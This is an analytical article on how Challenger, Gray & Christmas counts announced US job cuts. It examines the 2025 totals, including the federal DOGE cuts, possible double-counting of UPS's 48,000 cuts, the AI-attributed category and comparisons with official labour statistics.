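# The 1.17 million US job cuts announced in 2025, as counted by Challenger

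## What the Challenger report counts and how

The private company Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles the Challenger report, a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers have announced. James E. Challenger founded the company in Chicago in 1966. Its main business is outplacement, which means that employers pay it to help the workers they dismiss find new jobs. It counted 1,170,821 announced cuts for January to November 2025, the most for those months since 2020 (*Challenger Report*, 2025).

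In this count, an announced job cut is a position that an employer has publicly said it will eliminate. Challenger counts it in the month of the announcement, whether or not anyone has left. Some of the affected workers leave within weeks, some leave years later, and some keep their jobs because the employer changes its mind.

Challenger, an outplacement firm, does not explain in its reports why it publishes a free monthly count of job cuts. It has an obvious commercial motive, since employers planning layoffs are its customers and the count puts its name in the news every month. The web version of the November 2025 report ends with an advertisement for outplacement. This motive does not make the figures wrong. Readers do have to piece together the firm's counting rules from footnotes and passing remarks.

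The firm compares individual months as far back as 1993, and the quarterly table in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) starts in 1989. The oldest figures may be less reliable. Cuts rose from 9,850 in the first quarter of 1989 to 107,052 in the same quarter of 1990, which looks more like a result of incomplete early coverage than a change in the economy. The 1992 total is almost certainly an estimate, because it is exactly 500,000 and marked with an asterisk, and the last two quarters of that year differ by a single job.

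### From an announcement to an entry

Challenger's research department looks for layoff plans in public statements and government filings, according to Ohio Society of CPAs' *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025). Challenger has also confirmed that it works from news accounts of corporate announcements, according to *A correction on those layoff numbers*, a post from about 2013 by the Empire Center, a New York think tank. CME Group's *US*, an undated definition page from the exchange operator, instead traces the count to mass-layoff data from state labor departments. Challenger's own account is the better guide, although the government filings it reads may well include notices that those departments publish.

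Challenger then assigns each cut a reason, a place and one of 30 industries, which include government. The place is the employer's headquarters unless the announcement names the site of the layoffs, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025). Washington, D.C., accounts for 303,778 of the 2025 cuts because Challenger assigns federal agency cuts to the city under this rule, even though the agencies have staff in every state.

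The headquarters rule misled the Empire Center, which reported that New York led the nation in jobs lost to layoffs. It withdrew the claim when it realized that Challenger counts cuts in the state where a company has its head office, and New York has many head offices. Federal data on mass layoffs showed 34,143 unemployment claims in New York over the last quarter of 2012 and the first quarter of 2013, compared with more than 223,000 in California.

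Challenger's figure for job cuts at the equipment maker Caterpillar can be compared with the company's own announcement. *Caterpillar is cutting more than 10,000 jobs* (Addady, 2015) reported that the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2015 that it would cut between 4,000 and 5,000 jobs by the end of 2016. *Caterpillar Cuts* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2015), a ranking of the year's largest announcements, lists 5,000. Challenger therefore used the top of the range and counted the whole plan at once, although some of the departures were more than a year away. Caterpillar had also warned of a further 5,000 cuts by the end of 2018, which Challenger treated as a possibility and did not count.

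If the monthly count treated Caterpillar's cuts as the ranking did, it added all 5,000 to September 2015 and none to the months when the workers left. Hewlett-Packard announced a much larger plan that September, to lay off 30,000 people, which equaled about 15% of Challenger's total for the third quarter.

A recent case suggests that the practice has not changed. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reported 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and 15,790 in Ohio, the company's home state, up from 1,380. Blumenfeld gives no separate number for Procter & Gamble, but both jumps are hard to explain unless Challenger counted most or all of the four-year plan in one month.

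These are inferences from cases. Challenger's monthly reports from late 2025 contain no rule for ranges or for plans that run over several years, and they leave other matters open too:

- **Repeated announcements.** Challenger adds them up. Its 2015 ranking credits the oil-services company Halliburton with 11,800 cuts from three announcements, and its competitor Schlumberger with 20,000 from two. The reports do not explain how the firm avoids counting a job twice when an employer restates or enlarges an old plan. There is a hint in the figures for October 2025, when, by the account in Marketplace's *What's it mean that October layoffs hit a 20-year high* (2025), the parcel carrier UPS made 48,000 cuts. Challenger's total for all of warehousing that month was 47,878, and for Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters, 46,710. Either the firm trimmed the UPS figure or it filed part of it elsewhere.
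- **Worldwide totals.** The reports refer to "U.S.-based employers", which settles where the employer is but not where the job is. Wolf Street, in *Layoffs beyond hype* (2023), a critical post on a finance blog, argued that Challenger counts US companies' cuts to their global workforce, and that no one knows what portion will fall in the United States. A list in Fortune (2015) that drew on Challenger's data lends this some support: it gives one Halliburton cut as 6,400 workers, or 8% of headcount, which is a share of the whole company and not of its American staff. Challenger's reports do not say whether it removes foreign jobs when an employer breaks them out.

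People compile the count by reading announcements, and they sometimes misread them. In 2015, Challenger at first listed the chemical company DuPont with 9,100 cuts in connection with the spinoff of its Chemours business. The correct figure was 5% to 7% of that, or about 450 to 640 jobs.

### How a cut gets its reason

Challenger publishes a table of cuts by cited reason, assigning each cut to a category based on what the employer said. The 28 categories for 2025 add up to exactly the year's total of 1,206,374, so no cut is counted in two of them. If an employer blames both weak demand and new software, Challenger must therefore put all its cuts in one category or divide them between two. Challenger does not explain in its reports how it chooses.

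| Kind of reason (not Challenger's own grouping) | Challenger's categories in 2025 |
|---|---|
| State of the business | Market/Economic Conditions; Demand Downturn; Financial Loss; Contract Loss; Bankruptcy |
| Reorganization | Closing; Restructuring; Cost-Cutting; Consolidation; Acquisition/Merger; Relocation (Domestic); Relocation (International); Outsourcing Operations to Another US Company; Voluntary Severance/Buyouts |
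| Technology | Artificial Intelligence; Technological Update (possibly AI); Plant Upgrades |
| Government action | DOGE Actions; DOGE Downstream Impact; Federal Cuts/Shutdown; Tariffs; EV Tax Credit Expiration; Government Regulations |
| Other | Labor Dispute; Natural Disaster; COVID-19; COVID Recovery; No Reason Provided |

The two DOGE headings refer to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. DOGE Actions covers direct cuts to federal staff and contractors, while DOGE Downstream Impact covers cuts at private and nonprofit organizations that lost federal money.

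The headings overlap, and they mix events that happen to a company, such as tariffs, with actions the company takes, such as a closing or restructuring, which a tariff may have caused. A retailer that shuts stores after a bad year could fit under Closing, Demand Downturn or Market/Economic Conditions, depending largely on how its press office worded the announcement. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions that the count reflects the reasons employers give and is not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

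Challenger has had an Artificial Intelligence category only since 2023, and it recorded 71,825 cuts there through the end of 2025. The category includes only cuts that employers explicitly attribute to AI. Cuts attributed to automation or other new technology without mention of AI go under Technological Update, which the 2025 tables label "possibly AI" to reflect the firm's own suspicion. Andy Challenger, now the firm's chief revenue officer, told reporters in mid-2025 that some companies may avoid naming AI because they "don't want press on it", as Ohio Society of CPAs noted. Employers can also attribute to AI cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call AI washing. Challenger's method does not check for either practice.

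### What goes in, what stays out and what never comes off

Some announced cuts are not dismissals. Challenger notes under its monthly tables that employers identify some reductions as workers who will take early retirement or "other special considerations" to leave. The buyout category had only 1,295 cuts in 2025, but it includes only those for which a buyout was the filed reason, so other voluntary exits are probably listed under headings such as Restructuring. Haver Analytics' *Challenger Job Cut Announcements Pull Back* (2013) says more broadly that employers make many announced cuts through attrition, when people leave and no one replaces them, or never make them at all.

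The number of job cuts an employer announces may include open positions and abandoned hiring plans, according to CME Group (2025), so not every cut affects a job that someone holds. Challenger's reports do not discuss vacancies, and a firm that works from public statements would often have no way to separate them from filled jobs.

The count also misses some lost jobs. A company that freezes hiring and lets its staff shrink adds nothing to the count unless it publishes a number of jobs to be eliminated. The same is true of an employer that cuts a few people at a time over a long period, as CME Group points out, and of a restaurant or workshop that lets four people go without press coverage. Vacancies that lapse are not counted either.

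Challenger did answer two questions about how it counted the federal layoffs of early 2025. One was whether it included probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires without full civil-service protection. The administration tried to dismiss tens of thousands of them, and 24,000 were reinstated after court orders. The firm explained that it had not counted these dismissals as a group (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Federal Cuts Dominate March 2025 Total*, 2025). It told Reuters that some may still have been included through individual agencies' plans (Mutikani, *US announced job cuts surge in March on Doge hit*, 2025).

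When a federal agency rescinds layoffs, Challenger records the recalled workers as planned hires in a separate table and does not subtract them from the cuts. It did this for 3,972 rescinded layoffs in March 2025 and another 5,656 in September. The total is therefore a gross figure, at least for the government. The reports describe no procedure for removing cuts that a private employer announces but does not carry out.

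### The official measures

Government layoff statistics record different events, and readers often confuse them. The *layoffs and discharges* figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) comes closest to measuring how many people lose their jobs. It estimates how many workers small and large businesses dismissed, whether or not they announced the cuts. The survey counts people who quit or retire in other categories. It does not collect employers' reasons for dismissing workers, so it cannot confirm or refute a cited reason.

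*Initial claims* are first-time applications for unemployment benefits. The Labor Department publishes the number weekly, which makes it the fastest official signal of layoffs, but it leaves out dismissed workers who do not apply.

A *WARN notice* looks more like a Challenger entry because it also comes before the job cuts. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires larger employers, generally those with 100 or more workers, to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Each filing gives the company, the number of workers, the date and the location, according to LayoffTracker, a website that collects them. A company's announcement that it will cut several thousand jobs by the end of next year gives much less detail, and it may never lead to a notice if the cuts are abroad or spread thinly over many sites.

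A single layoff plan can appear in all of these series. Challenger counts the cuts when the employer announces them, WARN notices follow about two months before a large American site closes, JOLTS counts the dismissals when they happen, and the claims data count people once they apply for benefits. Adding the series together would count the same job several times.

There is some evidence that announced job cuts help predict later layoffs. Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) compared quarterly Challenger totals with JOLTS layoffs and discharges, leaving out the pandemic. In a Granger causality test, past Challenger totals improved forecasts of the JOLTS series, and the result was significant at the 1% level. The test does not establish that announcements cause layoffs, or what share of announced cuts employers carry out.

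### Why one month can mislead

The economist first had to adjust the Challenger figures for the time of year, because the firm does not. Employers tend to announce cuts early in the year. Between 1989 and 2025, the first quarter averaged 207,756 cuts and the third quarter 176,025. A rise from December to January may therefore mean very little, and it is safer to compare a month with the same month a year earlier. A year-to-date total, which runs from January to the latest month, should likewise be compared with the same months of another year.

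Even that comparison is imperfect, because employers' habits have changed. From 2003 to 2013 they announced an average of 74,733 cuts a month in the fourth quarter, but in the following decade only 42,927, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). Andy Challenger attributes the drop to companies coming to see layoffs before the holidays as cruel, and as bad publicity once workers could complain on social media.

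Large employers cause sharper swings in the monthly count than the calendar does. Warehousing cuts rose from 984 in September 2025 to 47,878 in October, the month of the UPS announcement, when they made up nearly a third of the national total. The number of plans varies far less than the number of jobs cut. Challenger tracked about 350 plans with 275,240 cuts in March, when federal agencies dominated the count, and just under 400 plans with 54,064 cuts in September.

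## January to September 2025, when federal cuts dominated the count

US employers announced 946,426 job cuts from January through September 2025, up 55% from the same months of 2024. More than half came in the first quarter, when most cuts were in government. The table below gives Challenger's monthly totals and shows its two DOGE categories separately.

| Month | All cuts, 2024 | All cuts, 2025 | DOGE Actions | DOGE Downstream Impact | All other reasons, 2025 |
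|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 82,307 | 49,795 | 0 | 0 | 49,795 |
| February | 84,638 | 172,017 | 63,583 | 894 | 107,540 |
| March | 90,309 | 275,240 | 216,670 | 3,535 | 55,035 |
| April | 64,789 | 105,441 | 2,919 | 2,516 | 100,006 |
| May | 63,816 | 93,816 | 872 | 3,514 | 89,430 |
| June | 48,786 | 47,999 | 2,635 | 1,292 | 44,072 |
| July | 25,885 | 62,075 | 3,000 | 1,305 | 57,770 |
| August | 75,891 | 85,979 | 2,600 | 4,290 | 79,089 |
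| September | 72,821 | 54,064 | 1,474 | 3,630 | 48,960 |
| Total | 609,242 | 946,426 | 293,753 | 20,976 | 631,697 |

The monthly totals come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Several monthly DOGE figures are differences between consecutive year-to-date totals, and the last column is the remainder.

January had the fewest cuts of any January since 2022. Andy Challenger noted in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *January 2025 Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Rise 28% to 49,795* (2025) that large announcements had already followed in the first days of February. February's total was the highest since July 2020. Federal agencies accounted for 62,242 of the cuts and retailers for 38,956, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *February 2025 Job Cuts Surge on DOGE Actions, Retail Woes* (2025).

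In March, government cuts reached 216,215, all of them federal, and made up 79% of the cuts announced that month. Only April and May 2020 had higher totals across all employers in Challenger's records. Government cuts had never been so high in one month. Before 2024, their monthly high was 54,182, in September 2011, nearly all from an Army plan to eliminate 50,000 positions. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said March 2025 would have been fairly quiet without the federal plans.

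The surge in federal cuts ended abruptly after the first quarter. Employers announced 497,052 cuts in that quarter, including 279,445 government jobs. Government announced only 28,722 more cuts in the remaining nine months of the year, according to Blumenfeld. The smaller peaks in April, May and August came mostly from private companies.

### How Challenger counted the DOGE cuts

By the end of September, Challenger had attributed 293,753 job cuts to DOGE Actions, and it added none in the last three months of the year. Federal workers accounted for 289,363 of these cuts. The other 4,390 were presumably contractors' employees, whom the category also covers. The government sector's nine-month total was 299,755, including about 10,000 cuts that Challenger did not link to DOGE.

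Outsiders cannot check the DOGE figure agency by agency, because Challenger's reports contain no list. They mention only that the firm had tracked plans at 17 agencies in February and at 27 by the end of March. The timing offers a clue to what it counted. The administration gave agencies until March 13 to finalize their layoff plans, according to Government Executive (2025), a publication for federal managers, and two very large plans became public at about that time:

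- **Veterans Affairs.** The department planned to cut about 82,000 workers, according to an internal memo that Reuters saw and described in a list carried by GMA News.
- **Internal Revenue Service.** The tax agency was drafting plans to halve its staff of 90,000 through layoffs, attrition and buyouts, as SHRM, a human resources association, reported.

Together the two plans come to about 127,000 jobs, or 59% of the government cuts that Challenger recorded in March. The firm probably included at least one of them in its March total. If it counted both, more than two-fifths of the DOGE Actions figure comes from a leaked memo and a draft.

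The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned its planned mass layoffs that summer, as Choi, Gainor and Carroll noted in CNN's tracker of the federal cuts. Challenger does not appear to have subtracted any jobs from its running total for DOGE Actions, which rose by 3,000 in July and 2,600 in August. If the firm counted the plan in March, the 2025 total still includes about 80,000 jobs that the department decided not to cut in a mass layoff.

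Lawsuits do not seem to have lowered the total either. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) described many of the federal cuts as "in legal limbo". A month later, its *Summer Lull Ends* (2025) noted that courts had let many of them go ahead. The firm kept adding to the total in both months.

Challenger lists rescinded layoffs as planned hires rather than subtracting them from job cuts. Those it recorded in March and September equal about 3% of the cuts it attributed to DOGE Actions, so subtracting them would have left about 284,000.

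Challenger's treatment of deferred resignations is less clear, and it matters more because so many people were involved. Early in 2025 the administration sent federal workers an email titled "Fork in the Road", offering to let them resign but stay on the payroll for months, usually until September 30. Challenger does not say in its reports whether it counted those who accepted.

Challenger probably did not count the federal workers who accepted the administration's resignation offer as a block, at least at first. The administration reported 75,000 acceptances in February, according to Michigan Public (2025), while Challenger's total for all federal agencies that month was only 62,242. Challenger did not record them as buyouts either, since that category held just 1,027 cuts across the whole economy through September. Many of them may still be in the count indirectly. For example, an IRS employee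 who took the offer moved the agency closer to a staffing target that Challenger may already have recorded as job cuts.

### How many federal workers left

The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, estimated in December that about 317,000 federal employees would leave their jobs in 2025. The breakdown below combines figures from Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) and Bloomberg News' *Government Says Fed Workforce Down 317,000 Workers in 2025* (2025). The parts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding.

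| How they left | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Deferred resignation | 144,000 |
| Routine attrition | 129,000 |
| Involuntary departure (including 17,000 formal layoffs) | 24,000 |
| Early retirement or buyout | 21,000 |
| Total | 317,000 |

OPM's figure for deferred resignations is not entirely settled. The agency told Fortune (2025) in September that about 154,000 people had taken the offer, a number that would not fit the other rows of the table.

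GAO, Congress's audit office, counted nearly 378,000 departures at 22 major agencies, and 127,000 hires. OPM's figures were lower, at 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. GAO's hires include temporary employees, which may explain why both its numbers are higher. Both sets of figures give a net loss of about 250,000 jobs.

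Payroll data show similar losses. Federal employment fell by 277,000 between January and November 2025, from 3.015 million to 2.738 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal employment has fallen by 277,000 under Trump*. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, put the drop in civilian employees over the same months at 220,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that by January 2026 federal employment was 327,000, or 10.9%, below its October 2024 peak.

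Challenger's figure of 289,363 federal workers is fairly close to the number of jobs the government shed, but far higher than the number of people it laid off. The 17,000 formal layoffs equal 6% of Challenger's figure, and all involuntary departures together equal 8%. The administration shrank the workforce mainly by paying people to resign and leaving vacancies unfilled.

The two totals are also close partly by luck. OPM classed 129,000 of the departures as routine attrition. The remaining deferred resignations, buyouts, early retirements and involuntary departures come to about 189,000, or 65% of Challenger's count. Jobs did not necessarily disappear where agencies had planned to cut them. Veterans Affairs abandoned the largest known layoff plan, and the Defense Department lost the most employees.

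Most of the departures came long after the announcements. Challenger had recorded 280,253 cuts under DOGE Actions by the end of March. In the first half of the year, about 134,000 employees left the major agencies and the agencies hired 66,000, a net loss of 68,000, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Payroll data through August showed a decline of only 97,000 because people who had accepted deferred resignation were still being paid (Wolf Street, 2025). About 100,000 of them formally quit on September 30.

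The official data also still counted workers on administrative leave as active employees, including almost the entire staff of the former US Agency for International Development, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*. For much of 2025, the payroll figures therefore understated how many people had stopped working for the government, while Challenger's figure included many who were still working there.

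Some news reports treated the announcements as completed dismissals. CBS News' *Layoffs spiked by 205% last month to third-highest ever recorded* reported that more than 216,000 government employees were "fired from their jobs in March." That is nine times OPM's figure for involuntary departures in the whole year. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *DOGE-Related Plans to Cut Jobs Top 280,000 in Challenger Report* (2025) called them planned layoffs and cautioned that it was unclear whether all of them would lead to job losses.

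### Private companies and nonprofits

Employers outside government announced 646,671 job cuts from January to September, 13% more than in the same period of 2024. In several industries, employers announced a large part of their cuts in a single month.

| Industry | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 | Highest month of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 116,856 | 107,878 | April (27,021) |
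| Retail | 28,440 | 86,233 | February (38,956) |
| Services | 37,465 | 61,590 | May (22,492) |
| Financial | 36,217 | 46,386 | August (18,092) |
| Warehousing | 17,538 | 42,540 | April (22,050) |
| Pharmaceutical | 12,327 | 23,510 | August (19,112) |
| Nonprofit | 4,849 | 22,823 | May (8,565) |

Retail cuts tripled, and nearly half of them came in February. Employers across all industries attributed about 35,200 cuts to bankruptcy that month, out of 37,590 for the year through September, which suggests that a few failing retail chains caused both jumps. Store closings continued after February. Cuts in Challenger's Closing category, which also covers plants and business units, rose to 144,652 by September from 97,590 a year earlier. The bankruptcy and Closing categories overlap, so they are better read together.

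Nonprofits announced nearly five times as many cuts as in the same months of 2024. Many had lost federal grants, but they also faced rising costs and a weak economy, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2025 Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025). The nonprofit total therefore doesn't measure the same thing as DOGE Downstream Impact, though the two figures are close. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) links 1,375 of the 2,496 nonprofit cuts in April to lost DOGE-related funding. In September, nonprofits announced only 672 cuts while the Downstream category grew by 3,630, so most of that month's additions came from other kinds of organization; Challenger mentions health and education.

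The two DOGE categories are also hard to tell apart. Layoffs at a company that lost a federal contract could count under DOGE Actions because the company was a contractor, under Downstream Impact because federal spending was canceled, or under the general category Contract Loss, which had 12,520 cuts by September.

Technology companies announced the most cuts of any private industry from January to September, but 8% fewer than in the same period of 2024. At midyear, their total had been 27% higher than a year earlier. The comparison reversed because they had announced an exceptionally high 39,563 cuts in August 2024. Andy Challenger blamed AI and uncertainty over work visas for much of the disruption in the industry, although employers across all sectors explicitly attributed only 17,375 cuts to AI through September.

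Challenger seems to have changed the reason it gave for some of the spring's cuts. Its year-to-date figure for Restructuring fell from 67,627 in the April report to 62,015 in the May report, while the overall total rose by exactly the number of cuts announced in May. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the firm moved at least 5,600 cuts to another category.

Challenger's monthly reports for this period do not name the private employers with the largest cuts. Its tables by state and industry give some indication of who they were:

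- **February, Ohio.** The state's total went from 2,951 at the end of January to 22,592 a month later. Given the wave of retail bankruptcies, the likeliest explanation is a failing chain with its headquarters there.
- **April, Georgia.** Warehousing companies announced 22,050 cuts, according to CME Group. Georgia's total stood at 267 at the end of February and 26,354 at the end of May. As in October, UPS probably accounts for most of both figures.
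- **June, Ohio.** Makers of consumer products announced 9,500 cuts, and Ohio had 9,709. This points to Procter & Gamble.
- **August, New Jersey.** The state had 35,065 of the month's 85,979 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025). Drug companies and financial firms led the national count that month, and a few large employers in New Jersey could explain much of both industries' totals.

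Employers cited tariffs for only 5,847 cuts through September, or 0.6% of the total. There were 63 in the first quarter, all in retail, and 1,350 in April. Tariff-related cuts peaked at about 3,500 in July, when car makers announced 4,975 cuts and mainly blamed tariffs. In the August report, Andy Challenger argued that tariffs, along with inflation and economic uncertainty, were driving retailers into bankruptcy and forcing them to close stores. The table lists such cuts under Bankruptcy or Closing, so if he is right, the tariff category misses many of the cuts that tariffs helped cause.

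## October 2025, when employers announced 153,000 cuts

US employers announced 153,074 job cuts in October 2025, up 183% from September's 54,064 and 175% from the 55,597 of October 2024. The total was the highest for any October since 2003, when they announced 171,874, and for any fourth-quarter month since 2008, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025). It slightly exceeded the 152,116 cuts announced in the whole fourth quarter of 2024.

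October's cuts brought the 2025 total to 1,099,500, the most for January through October since 2020. Challenger's report lists 2,304,755 cuts for the same months of 2020, but the firm's quarterly table shows that number as the total for all of 2020. According to CME Group, the correct ten-month figure is 2,162,904, which is still higher than the 2025 total.

Econofact's later fact check, *Were announced layoffs in October 2025 the highest for any October* (2025), confirmed the comparison with 2003 but wrongly added that no single month had been higher since the fourth quarter of 2008. March 2025 was much higher, at 275,240. October's total was the highest since 2008 only among fourth-quarter months.

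### Where the increase came from

Warehousing and technology companies accounted for three-quarters of the rise from September.

| Industry | September | October | Change | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehousing | 984 | 47,878 | +46,894 | 47% |
| Technology | 5,639 | 33,281 | +27,642 | 28% |
| Industrial goods | 806 | 8,157 | +7,351 | 7% |
| Food | 4,074 | 10,622 | +6,548 | 7% |
| Nonprofit | 672 | 4,828 | +4,156 | 4% |
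| Government | 4,482 | 7,883 | +3,401 | 3% |
| All other industries | 37,407 | 40,425 | +3,018 | 3% |
| Total | 54,064 | 153,074 | +99,010 | 100% |

Outside warehousing and technology, announced cuts rose 52%, from 47,441 in September to 71,915 in October, and 24 of Challenger's 30 industries had more cuts than the month before. But across all industries, the number of separate plans grew only about an eighth, from just under 400 to nearly 450, while the average plan grew from roughly 135 jobs to 340. A few very large announcements therefore account for most of the increase in total cuts.

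John Challenger, the firm's chief executive, cited "48,000 from UPS, potentially 30,000 from Amazon" and said companies had not announced layoffs of that size since 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Layoffs rise to recession-like levels through October, new report says* (2025).

Challenger seems to class Amazon as a technology company. Its hiring table for October lists 250,466 planned hires in technology, which must include the 250,000 seasonal workers Amazon said it would hire. Washington state, where Amazon has its headquarters, had 40,108 cuts in October, more than in the previous nine months combined. Amazon probably accounts for a large part of that, but the report does not show whether the firm counted the full 30,000 that its chief executive called only a potential figure. In January 2026 Challenger recorded another 16,000 cuts at Amazon, according to Blumenfeld, and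 some of those could be jobs it had already counted in October.

### The UPS cuts

The UPS announcement is easier to check because the company described its job cuts in several public documents. The 48,000 figure combines two programs. In its third-quarter results of October 28, UPS (2025) reported cutting about 34,000 operational positions in the first nine months of the year. It also listed a program called Fit to Serve, which covered about 14,000 positions, mostly in management.

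UPS had eliminated the 34,000 operational positions before October. Brian Dykes, its finance chief, told investors that nearly a third of the reduction came in September and that about 90% of the drivers who took a buyout left on August 31 (*Earnings call transcript*, 2025). He told Fortune (2025) that UPS had made the cuts largely through attrition and targeted buyouts, and that most affected part-time roles.

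Most of the management cuts came even earlier. UPS began Fit to Serve in 2023 and had spent $463 million on it by the end of September 2025, according to UPS's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It spent only $47 million of that in 2025 and expected to spend about $10 million more. Spending doesn't show exactly when people left, but the program was almost over. ClickOrlando's *UPS cuts 48,000 jobs in the year to date* (2025) therefore probably attributed too many of the cuts to 2025.

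UPS had also disclosed much of the announcement earlier. In January 2024 it said it would cut 12,000 jobs, mainly managers and contractors (Los Angeles Times, *UPS to cut 12,000 jobs 5 months after reaching union deal*, 2024). This plan appears to be an earlier version of Fit to Serve, which NTD's *UPS Announces 20,000 Cuts in 2025* dates to early 2024. In its first-quarter results of April 29, 2025, UPS (2025) listed all 14,000 Fit to Serve positions and said it expected to cut about 20,000 operational positions that year.

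By April, UPS had disclosed 34,000 of the 48,000 cuts. In October, it disclosed that it had cut 14,000 more operational positions than planned, exceeding its target by 70%, according to Bloomberg's *UPS Jumps After Sweeping Job Cuts Push Profit Above Estimates* (2025). The 14,000 figure matches the size of Fit to Serve by coincidence.

#### How much of it Challenger counted

Challenger appears to have counted nearly all of UPS's 48,000 cuts in October. It recorded 47,878 warehousing cuts that month, up from fewer than 1,000 in September. Georgia, where UPS is based, had 46,710 cuts in October, compared with 31,339 in the previous nine months. If Challenger had counted only the 14,000 newly disclosed positions, other warehousing companies would have had to announce about 34,000 cuts in the same month.

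Georgia's total is still 1,290 short of 48,000. UPS had closed 93 buildings during the year, so Challenger may have assigned some of the cuts to other states.

Challenger probably counted some UPS positions twice. Warehousing companies announced 22,050 cuts in April, when UPS disclosed its plan for 20,000. If Challenger included that plan in April and all 34,000 operational cuts in October, its 2025 total counts 20,000 positions twice.

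It is less clear whether Challenger had already counted the management cuts in an earlier year. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Announced By US-Based Companies Surge 136% to 82,307* (2024), the firm's release for January 2024, does not mention UPS. That month's total could include the 12,000 cuts, since the industries named in the release account for only about 52,000 of the 82,307. Georgia, where UPS is based, had also recorded 15,317 cuts by May 2024, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025). No one can settle the question unless Challenger publishes its list of entries.

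The table below recalculates October under different treatments of UPS, assuming that Challenger counted all 48,000 cuts.

| Treatment of UPS | October 2025 total | Change from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 48,000 cuts included, as published | 153,074 | +175% |
| Without the 34,000 cuts disclosed by April | about 119,000 | +114% |
| Without any UPS cuts | about 105,000 | +89% |

Even the lowest total is more than twice the October average of 47,086 for 2014 to 2024, so October 2025 was an unusually heavy month with or without UPS. The claim to a 22-year record is weaker, because if UPS were left out altogether, October 2025 would fall below October 2008, when employers announced 112,884 cuts (Moeller, 2008, *U.S. Challenger Layoffs Highest Since 2004*).

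The problem is small for the year as a whole. The 34,000 cuts that UPS had disclosed by April equal about 3% of the 2025 total, but 22% of October's.

Employers usually announce job cuts before making them, but nearly a third of the October total seems to consist of positions that UPS had already eliminated. Those cuts could not add to layoffs in the following months, which limits what the October figure can predict.

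UPS announced another 30,000 cuts in January 2026, which Challenger put under transportation, according to Blumenfeld. Transportation had only 215 cuts in October 2025. Comparisons of the two years by industry should therefore combine transportation and warehousing.

#### Why UPS cut the jobs

Challenger's report suggests that the surge in warehousing cuts reflected overcapacity after the pandemic and restructuring driven by automation. UPS put more weight on its decision to reduce the volume it handled for Amazon, its largest customer, by more than half between 2024 and June 2026. In the third quarter, Amazon's volume was down 21.2% from a year earlier. Automation also contributed. UPS had installed new systems in 35 facilities over the past year and expected automated processes to handle 66% of its volume in the fourth quarter, up from 63%.

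Cost-cutting was the top reason in Challenger's October table, with 50,437 cuts, nearly twice its total for the previous nine months. Artificial intelligence was second, with 31,039. The UPS cuts probably also explain this order. No other category that month was large enough to include all of them, so unless Challenger divided them among several reasons, AI would have been first without them.

### The comparison with 2003

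Andy Challenger compared October 2025 with October 2003, when, he argued, the spread of cell phones was disrupting telecommunications. In 2025, he said, a "disruptive technology is changing the landscape" again. ThinkAdvisor (2025) and other outlets repeated the comparison.

News reports from 2003 give it only limited support. *Job cuts surged in October*, an Associated Press story in The Vindicator, reported that car companies made the most cuts that month, followed by retailers. Challenger's 2025 report mentions telecommunications and retail, where it attributes the cuts to acquisitions, but not the car industry. Cell phones may well have led to some job losses in 2003, but they do not explain why the total was so high.

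Announced cuts rose suddenly in both October 2003 and October 2025. In 2003 they more than doubled from 76,506 in September, after five months below 100,000 and a run of good economic news, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Announced October Job Cuts Turn Sharply North* (2003). The US labor force was smaller then, so the same number of cuts would have affected a larger share of workers.

John Challenger said in 2003 that October had become one of the worst months for job cuts because many companies were finalizing their budgets, according to CNN/Money's *Job-cut announcements jump* (2003). The firm's view of the season had changed by 2025, when Andy Challenger called it "surprising to see so many in October", given that the fourth-quarter average had fallen after 2013 from 74,733 cuts a month to 42,927.

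Those averages overstate the change in employers' habits, because employers also announced fewer cuts in the rest of the year. Excluding 2020, when the pandemic caused an enormous spike in the spring, the monthly average for January to September fell by 37% between 2003–2013 and 2014–2024. The fourth-quarter average fell by 47%. Employers did shift some announcements away from the end of the year, but most of the fourth-quarter decline was part of a general fall in announced cuts.

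The heavy October in 2025 was unusual, but employers had sometimes announced many cuts late in the year, even after social media made holiday layoffs embarrassing. The fourth quarter had more cuts than any other quarter in both 2018 and 2022.

### Reading the number during the shutdown

Challenger published the October figures on November 6, more than a month into the federal government shutdown. The shutdown had stopped officials from collecting and publishing job market data, according to The Washington Times (2025). The latest official employment report covered August, when employers added only 22,000 jobs and the unemployment rate was 4.3%. The Federal Reserve, businesses and other planners had to rely mainly on private data, as Argus Media noted, and Challenger's monthly count was one of the few new figures they had.

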